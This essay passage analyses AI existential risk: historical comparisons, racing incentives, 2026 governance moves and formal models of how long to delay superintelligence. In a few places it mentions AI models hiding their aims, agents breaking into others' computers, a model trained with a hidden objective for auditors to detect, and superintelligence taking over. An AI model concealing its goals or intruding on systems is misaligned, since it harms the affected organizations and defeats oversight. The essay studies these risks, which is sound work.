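In June 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago warned the American government that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would set off an arms race. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads. Governments did limit nuclear testing and the spread of the bomb during those decades. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The large cuts in warheads came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow, and about 12,000 remain.

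New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year in the other's country. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. China, which had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding more, was never a party to the treaty. Governments have not rebuilt the arsenals they dismantled, so most of the reduction in warheads has lasted. But most of the agreements that produced it have ended, and nuclear war will remain a danger as long as the weapons exist.

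The warning on climate change was also early and accurate. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, which is close to modern estimates. Governments adopted a convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but the agreement lets each country choose its own target. The United States left it for the second time in January 2026.

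Some of the response to climate change has worked. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from an estimate of more than 3°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Late action still helps because each fraction of a degree avoided reduces the damage, but it would not help against a danger with a single point of no return once that point had passed.

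### Does AI resemble the successes?

Ozone loss and smallpox were both relatively easy to see, because satellites could map the ozone hole and smallpox covered its victims in a rash. Both also had few sources. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Smallpox infected only people, so it could not return from animals. The remedies were cheap too. Manufacturers found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, and a dose of smallpox vaccine cost very little. Climate change, by contrast, has billions of sources, and for decades the alternatives to fossil fuels cost more. Four cases can't prove that these features decide the outcome, but they are a reasonable basis for comparison.

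AI's closest similarity to the successful cases is that it has few producers. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips made mostly by TSMC in Taiwan. This advantage may not last, because other developers copy new methods within months, and nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once a company publishes them.

The harm from AI is only partly visible. Public reports describe AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers, which is more warning than people had about CFCs before 1974. But a model that hides its aims produces no visible sign comparable to a disease's rash or the ozone hole on a satellite map.

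The comparison between CFCs and AI is weakest on substitutes. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell the same customers something else. Specialized systems for breast screening or hurricane forecasting could supply some of AI's benefits without a superintelligence, but they can't replace a machine that does almost any mental work. A company that gave up on building such a machine would lose the product its investors are paying for.

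AI also advances much faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the years Congress takes to act. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years. The trend may well slow, but even at a quarter of that pace, a 13-year delay like the one before the Montreal Protocol would be far too long.

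### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each develop AI carefully or race. If both are careful, each gains 6 points. If only one races, it gains 9 and the other gains 2. If both race, each gains 5. If either races, there is also a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table gives their average scores, using these invented numbers.

| | B is careful | B races |
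|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 6, B 6 | A 1.8, B 8.1 |
| **A races** | A 8.1, B 1.8 | A 4.5, B 4.5 |

A and B each score higher by racing, whatever the other does. They therefore both race and get 4.5 points each, when they would have gotten 6 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies, each of which would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone.

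The result changes if the companies believe the danger is greater. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth only 4.5 points, so a company that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too. It will still race if it expects its rival to race, because 2.5 points are better than 1. The companies then need a way to check on each other more than they need to become less selfish.

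With these numbers, a company that trusts its rival will still race unless it puts the chance of disaster above one in three, which is higher than most of the forecasts of catastrophe. But the calculation counts only the company's own losses. If the company also cared about everyone else the disaster would kill, and scored the disaster as minus 40, the threshold would fall to about 6 per cent. This is one reason disagreement about the probability makes cooperation harder. A company that agrees with Pinker about the danger sees little reason to hold back, and its rivals know that.

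A law can change the scores directly. At the original 10 per cent risk, a 3-point penalty for racing would reduce the score for racing alone to 5.1 and the score for racing together to 1.5. Each company would then do better by being careful, whatever the other did. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that restrains both companies, even if it refuses to hold back first.

Amodei thinks competition can also help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better recruits, so others copy their practices. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, this would raise the reward for being careful. But his evidence comes from his own company, and he no longer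 thinks voluntary action is enough.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. In the text included in Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a pause.

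On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. On 29 September, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

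Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, it would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally
- tests by government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block training as well as release
- independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees
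- a wait before a much more capable model could help to build the next one
- limits on models whose safety and security have not kept pace with their abilities

The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, which may explain why Anthropic chose 14 for now. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes people can build it safely.

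David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to benefit the industry they govern. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small companies can't. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. A $20 million audit would take 0.04 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, and 40 per cent at one that earns $50 million. But the small company would have to pay only if its models were near the frontier, and training those already costs far more than an audit. Sacks's objection would become stronger if later governments extended the rules to smaller models, which some safety advocates also consider dangerous.

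Amodei's critics include people who want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. A company's motives for supporting a rule are a reason to have other people write and enforce the details, but they don't show that the rule is wrong. DuPont, for example, began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes and its American business already faced restrictions that foreign rivals did not. The ozone treaty served DuPont's commercial interest and was still a good one.

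Congress had passed no new AI law by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its own proposals.

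Governments can act much faster with powers they already have. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. Officials' concerns also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both cases are good evidence that governments can restrain leading companies. In September, the United States took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, so this time diplomats may have started on a hotline before the worst scare.

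International agreements have been weaker. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories acknowledge that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks means of enforcement. There is no penalty for ignoring the Paris Call, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricted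 trade with countries that did not join.

Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That would be very fast. Governments took more than two years to sign a treaty after the ozone hole was discovered, even though they had already been negotiating about CFCs.

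The European Union adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024, but has since postponed part of it. The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mainly concern uses such as recruitment, credit and medical devices, so the delay has little direct effect on the danger from superintelligence. It still shows how slowly even a willing legislature can work, since the technical standards that companies needed to follow the Act were not ready in time.

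### Pinker's remedy: engineering and ordinary regulation

Pinker would rely on the methods that made aeroplanes, medicines and electricity safer, including tests, standards and legal liability. Their great advantage is that they already exist and people can adjust them as they learn. They can also prevent harm. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but very few in the United States.

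Frances Kelsey of the FDA could refuse to approve thalidomide because of a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a badly made medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Regulators can anticipate further failures of a familiar kind, but governments have usually created the regulator only after the first failure. This is the main weakness of ordinary regulation as an answer to existential risk. Recent AI incidents may serve as the first failure without killing many people, in which case Pinker's approach could work.

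Liability also does too little to deter the largest risks, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The average harm is $1 trillion, but the company's average loss is at most $10 billion, a hundredth as much. If the disaster killed everyone, no court could hold the company liable. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest ones.

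### Diamandis's remedy: entrepreneurs and prizes

Diamandis offers a reward for solving a problem and lets anyone try. His first XPRIZE promised $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft into space twice within two weeks. A team backed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen won it in 2004, and the competitors together spent around ten times the prize money. Prizes attract outsiders whom a government might never have funded, and they cost nothing if everyone fails.

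Some safety research would suit this method. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. Sponsors could offer money for finding more carefully hidden objectives, or for cheaper air filters and faster software repairs.

A prize needs a criterion that judges can check, however, and nobody knows how to write one for the safety of a superintelligence. A method that finds every goal researchers have planted might still miss one that a more intelligent model had reason to hide. A prize also doesn't make anyone use the winning method. In the payoff table, a company still has the same reason to race if a safety technique would slow it down. Entrepreneurs supplied many of the substitutes for CFCs, but much of the demand came from the prospect of regulation.

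### Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy: an enforced ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence by treaty and back the ban with force. In their book, they suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute letter that also called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

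Governments could support a ban out of self-interest. If leaders believed that a superintelligence would kill their own citizens too, each would want to stop as long as the others did, as in the version of the payoff table with a 50 per cent risk. Inspectors could also check compliance, because large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and very few companies can make the chips. In these respects, AI is easier to control than the biological weapons that the Soviet Union went on making in secret.

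The hardest problem is that chips are only part of what developers need. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a limit on computing would have to become eight times stricter every two years to hold AI at the same level. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to ban research into better algorithms. Enforcing that ban would mean watching what scientists study and publish, which is much closer to Bostrom's surveillance state than counting chips is.

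The authority that enforced such a ban would also hold immense power. It would decide who could own powerful computers, and its experts might be the only people with access to the most capable systems. Like Bostrom's global authority, it would have no rivals to check it if it became corrupt. A strike on a nuclear power's data centre could also start the kind of war the ban's supporters want to avoid. Yudkowsky accepts this danger because he thinks the alternative is almost certain extinction. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent, a ban enforced by military threats could easily be the more dangerous choice.

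Monitoring large data centres would be useful for either a 90-day wait or a permanent ban, so people who disagree about the risk could still support building the tools the employees requested in July. They would also have to agree on who may use them, because a system that can enforce a short delay could later enforce a monopoly.

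## Would faster progress make humanity safer, and what risk is worth taking?

Slowing AI down, whether for 90 days or permanently, makes humanity safer only if it lowers the total danger. Techno-optimists can reply that waiting is dangerous too, because existing risks continue in the meantime. Comparing these dangers requires adding up risk over the whole future.

Let H be the accumulated hazard, the sum of the yearly hazard rates over a period. The chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe is e<sup>−H</sup>. At a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, H reaches 1 after 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is about 37 per cent. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. But if the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by 2 per cent a year, H never exceeds 0.05, and humanity has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

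The long-term outlook therefore depends heavily on whether the hazard falls, and how fast. If the hazard halved each time the number of years elapsed doubled, H would still grow without limit, so catastrophe would eventually be certain.

### Does going faster reduce the total?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, from transition risk, which people take once, when they move to a new condition. Nuclear arsenals create a state risk because each year they exist adds to the danger. Switching on the first superintelligence is mainly a transition risk.

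Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity must pass through three 50-year stages before it reaches safety, with risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year respectively. It must also take one dangerous step, which carries a 10 per cent risk at the normal pace.

| Pace | Chance of surviving the stages | Chance of surviving the step | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78% | 90% | 70% |
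| Twice as fast | 88% | 90% | 79% |
| Twice as fast, with less time for safety work | 88% | 75% | 66% |

Doubling the pace of progress halves the accumulated state risk but does not by itself change the step risk. If the hurry leaves safety researchers less prepared, doubling the pace no longer makes humanity safer once the step risk rises from 10 to about 21 per cent.

Stopping progress altogether would not bring safety either. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that a society frozen at its present level of technology would face the same hazard every year, so it would eventually suffer a catastrophe. Going back to the world of 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and polluting industrialization again.

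Running many dangerous experiments at once complicates transition risks. If the hazard rises in proportion to the pace of research, doubling the pace doubles the hazard for half as long, so the total hazard stays the same. But if it rises with the square of the pace, doubling the pace doubles the total hazard. That could happen if rushed laboratories make more mistakes, or if several new technologies are more dangerous together than they would be one at a time.

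### Can a richer society buy its way to safety?

So far, nothing explains why the hazard should fall. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner think growing wealth could lower it. In their model, a society can consume everything its technology allows, or give up some consumption for safety by banning risky products or paying to monitor diseases. The hazard is proportional to A<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep.

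In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, x, the hazard doubles. But if they hold their consumption at its old level, x halves and so does the hazard. Progress therefore lets people become safer without consuming less, but only if they choose to.

A society's choice between consumption and safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2<sup>γ</sup>. At a γ of 1.5, it falls to about a third. A poor society will accept new dangers in exchange for goods it badly needs. A rich one spends more on safety, because more goods add little and its people have good lives to lose.

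The hazard can therefore rise at first and fall later. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it to explain the astronomer Carl Sagan's "time of perils", in which people can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control the danger. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. At lower values, people keep wanting more goods so strongly that the hazard never falls far enough. Most estimates of γ from economic behaviour are above 1.

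Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today that starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity then has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for good. If technology jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of danger. These numbers are not forecasts, since they took today's hazard from an earlier economic report and chose the date of the peak to make their graph clear. With their settings, the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year, so the danger lasts for centuries.

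The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". An early version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, warned that even short-term stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects. But faster growth does raise transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

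This is the best theoretical support for the techno-optimist view that progress itself makes people safer, but it supports less than some optimists would like. In the model, growth reduces risk largely by leading people to accept strict regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that anyone who opposes all such sacrifices, as Marc Andreessen's manifesto might seem to, can't rely on their argument.

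The basic result also assumes that every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on their own fixed schedule while dangerous technologies accelerate, which turns a future with a good chance of survival into one where catastrophe is certain. If AI's abilities are improving faster than researchers' understanding of how to control them, AI looks more like this case than like balanced growth.

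The model's strongest results assume that a planner chooses the best policy for everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the hazard from falling. In a 2019 forum discussion of the model's early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Nuclear weapons are a good example, since some of the world's richest countries are spending heavily to modernize their arsenals.

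Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, considered the case where the hazard is low today but the peak ahead is very high. Suppose people could either stop progress at a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, or go through a peak that carries a 50 per cent risk and then be permanently safe. Stopping gives them a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years but almost no chance of surviving the next hundred thousand, so the better choice depends on how much the distant future matters.

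### Does the time of perils have to end?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that many people who worry about existential risk have assumed that the risk will fall. He starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of future centuries is (1 − r)/r, which is four if r is 20 per cent and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent.

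In this model, halving the risk for the present century alone is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. When the starting risk is higher, halving it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe this century, but humanity is less likely to survive through later centuries, and these effects cancel out. Reducing the risk by a given fraction is therefore no more valuable if the world is very dangerous than if it is fairly safe.

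The result changes if the danger is temporary. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent per century during the time of perils. The value is measured in centuries like the present one.

| Length of the time of perils | Risk afterwards is 1% per century | Risk afterwards is 0.1% per century | Risk afterwards is 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
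| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares the short version to a weekend with a 20 per cent chance of death each day. It would make sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. Someone facing the same daily risk for a year would almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

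He then considers three reasons to expect a short time of perils, but none persuades him. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. If all countries acted as one, a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would be part of a state with only 20 times as many people to protect. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but on Ord's figures natural causes account for very little of the danger. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would probably not leave a colony on Mars alone.

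Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the better arguments, but he had two main doubts about it. The early version he criticized attributed risk to consumption, while he thinks the danger from engineered viruses and AI comes from advancing technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model makes risk depend directly on technology, which answers that objection. He also doubted the assumption of good policy, since each country has a reason to leave the cost of safety to others, and the newer model does not remove this doubt.

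Thorstad calls the arguments inconclusive, and he later explained that he wanted readers to judge for themselves how weak they are. His objections count against both Bostrom and the optimists. If the hazard never falls, faster progress can't save humanity, and preventing a catastrophe this century may only postpone it.

He deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help people avoid wars and defend against new biological weapons. In that case, humanity might have to take a single large transition risk to end many state risks.

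### What would slowing AI down achieve?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI companies. If a company spreads the same advances over more months, the transition risk stays the same and the state risk rises, because people live with each dangerous model for longer. Delay helps only if researchers use the time to make later models safer.

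Gan illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". At full speed, a company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the risk below about 1 per cent a month without delaying any advance by more than a year.

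To meet that limit, safety research would have to cut the hazard of the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. If each halving took 2.9 months with all the company's computers working on safety, this would take about 17 of the 30 months available. The company also needs computers to develop its models, but computing power in the example quadruples every year. A company that starts a year late can therefore match the original pace of development with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety.

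In Gan's example, a policy of this kind reduces the risk to 8 per cent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in his main estimate. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. This is a strong argument for delaying for safety work, but it depends on how much protection a month of research provides, which nobody has measured. If the research were less than 57 per cent as productive as in Gan's main estimate, no policy could keep both promises.

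Competition makes it harder to predict how speed affects risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always makes powerful AI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on how much the companies already have.

### Future generations or people alive now?

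Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, people could disagree about how much of it to accept. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view, under which future generations count too. If humanity can spread through space, every year of delay prevents an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because the future could last for billions of years. One per cent of a billion years is ten million, so reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

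In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which considers the interests of people alive now, and they can't wait ten million years. Most will die within decades if nothing changes, and some are already dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

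The conclusions differ mainly because Bostrom changed the question. He did not renounce the earlier argument, and he had already written in the 2003 paper that people who take a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of its conclusion.

### Where does 97 per cent come from?

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is in the early thirties. If a superintelligence cured ageing, people might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, they would live another 1,400 years on average.

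If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it increases average remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true when x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the length of the new lives. If success gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 per cent.

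The 97 per cent limit applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. A patient who would accept an operation with a 90 per cent risk should still wait a month if the disease is slow and a better surgeon will be available by then. Similarly, someone who accepts all of Bostrom's figures could reject a launch at a much lower risk if waiting would make it safer.

### How long should people wait?

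In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls each year as researchers make progress on safety, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m<sub>1</sub> the rate after it (1/1,400). If the initial risk is p<sub>0</sub> and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

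If this is negative, people should launch immediately. The table gives the best delay for several cases.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because it soon removes most of the danger, and also when it is so slow that people would die waiting for little benefit. The best delay is longest when the pace of safety work is between these extremes. If safety work halves the risk every year, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 3 per cent.

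The best delay is much longer for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. For that person, the harm in waiting comes from other existential risks, not from ordinary deaths. If the initial AI risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and the other risks add up to 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is 29 years instead of 8 months. It drops to about 8 years if the other risks are 1 per cent a year. The state risks that Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasize therefore matter a great deal on this impersonal view.

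Bostrom's estimate of the best delay also depends on how people value their future years. In the same case, with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years by 3 per cent annually raises the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, people should launch at once. If they value each extra year somewhat less than the one before, they should wait about a year. Bostrom thinks this last assumption is realistic, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them.

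Safety work may also speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems. He therefore recommends moving fast at first and pausing later, for a few months or years in many of his scenarios. Tests can make the pause more useful if decision-makers launch when a system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing.

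The best launch date also varies from person to person. Someone who is old or gravely ill has less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favor an earlier launch. A cure for ageing that did not require superintelligence would favor a later one. If it cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, people would lose no more by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten.

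Bostrom also acknowledges that the paper's models treat the launch date as something one decision-maker can set, though many competing actors influence it. A badly designed pause could drive research into secret military projects or become permanent. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's high limits come mostly from longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied what happens when AI makes people richer. In his basic example, using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. People can stop at any time, keep their gains and face no further danger.

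Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the benefit of 10 per cent more consumption outweighs a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. People should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. Jones assumes that this ratio starts at six. How soon it reaches ten depends on γ, the same measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | How long to use AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
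|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

At a γ of 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the same method gives about eight years and a total risk of 8 per cent. With a γ of 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of no more than one in seven, because people who already live well gain too little from more goods to risk their lives for them. This seriously weakens any defence of a large extinction risk that rests on economic growth alone.

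Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces death rates too. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra goods do, according to the health research that Bostrom uses. To justify a dangerous launch, a techno-optimist therefore needs to show that superintelligence would greatly extend life.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that Jones treats a world without further progress as perfectly safe. If other dangers would remain after progress stopped, the case for continuing is stronger, provided that AI would reduce those dangers.

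### Objections to Bostrom's 2026 argument

Critics who discussed the paper with Bostrom online objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many also want their children to live happily and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that people might accept a delay for their children's sake but want to hurry for the sake of their ageing parents, so the effects may roughly cancel out. This reply works less well for the wish that humanity should continue, because there is no obvious matching reason to hurry. Bostrom accepted that people have this wish, but thought it belonged in a separate analysis.

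Some critics went further and said the assumptions determine the answer in advance. If only existing people count, and only AI can save them from ageing, then a huge gamble will look reasonable. Bostrom replied that he treats the person-affecting view as only one voice in a "moral parliament" and thinks it is useful to work out what each view implies. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. The critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

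A further objection is that death may not be the worst outcome. A few powerful people might use a superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude. Bostrom's formula counts every failure as zero years of life. If one failure in ten instead left people alive for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as success would be good, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 88 per cent. If every failure were like that, the limit would be 49 per cent.

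Critics also complained that the paper gives too little attention to other ways of extending life, such as medical research with more limited AI. Bostrom agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much a person wants humanity to continue, and a small change to the formula accounts for this. Let Y be the number of extra years of life that a person would value as much as humanity's survival, and assume that humanity survives if nobody builds a superintelligence. Launching one is then worthwhile only if (1 − x) × (1,400 + Y) is greater than 40 + Y.

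| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
| 12,200 | 10% |
| 134,600 | 1% |
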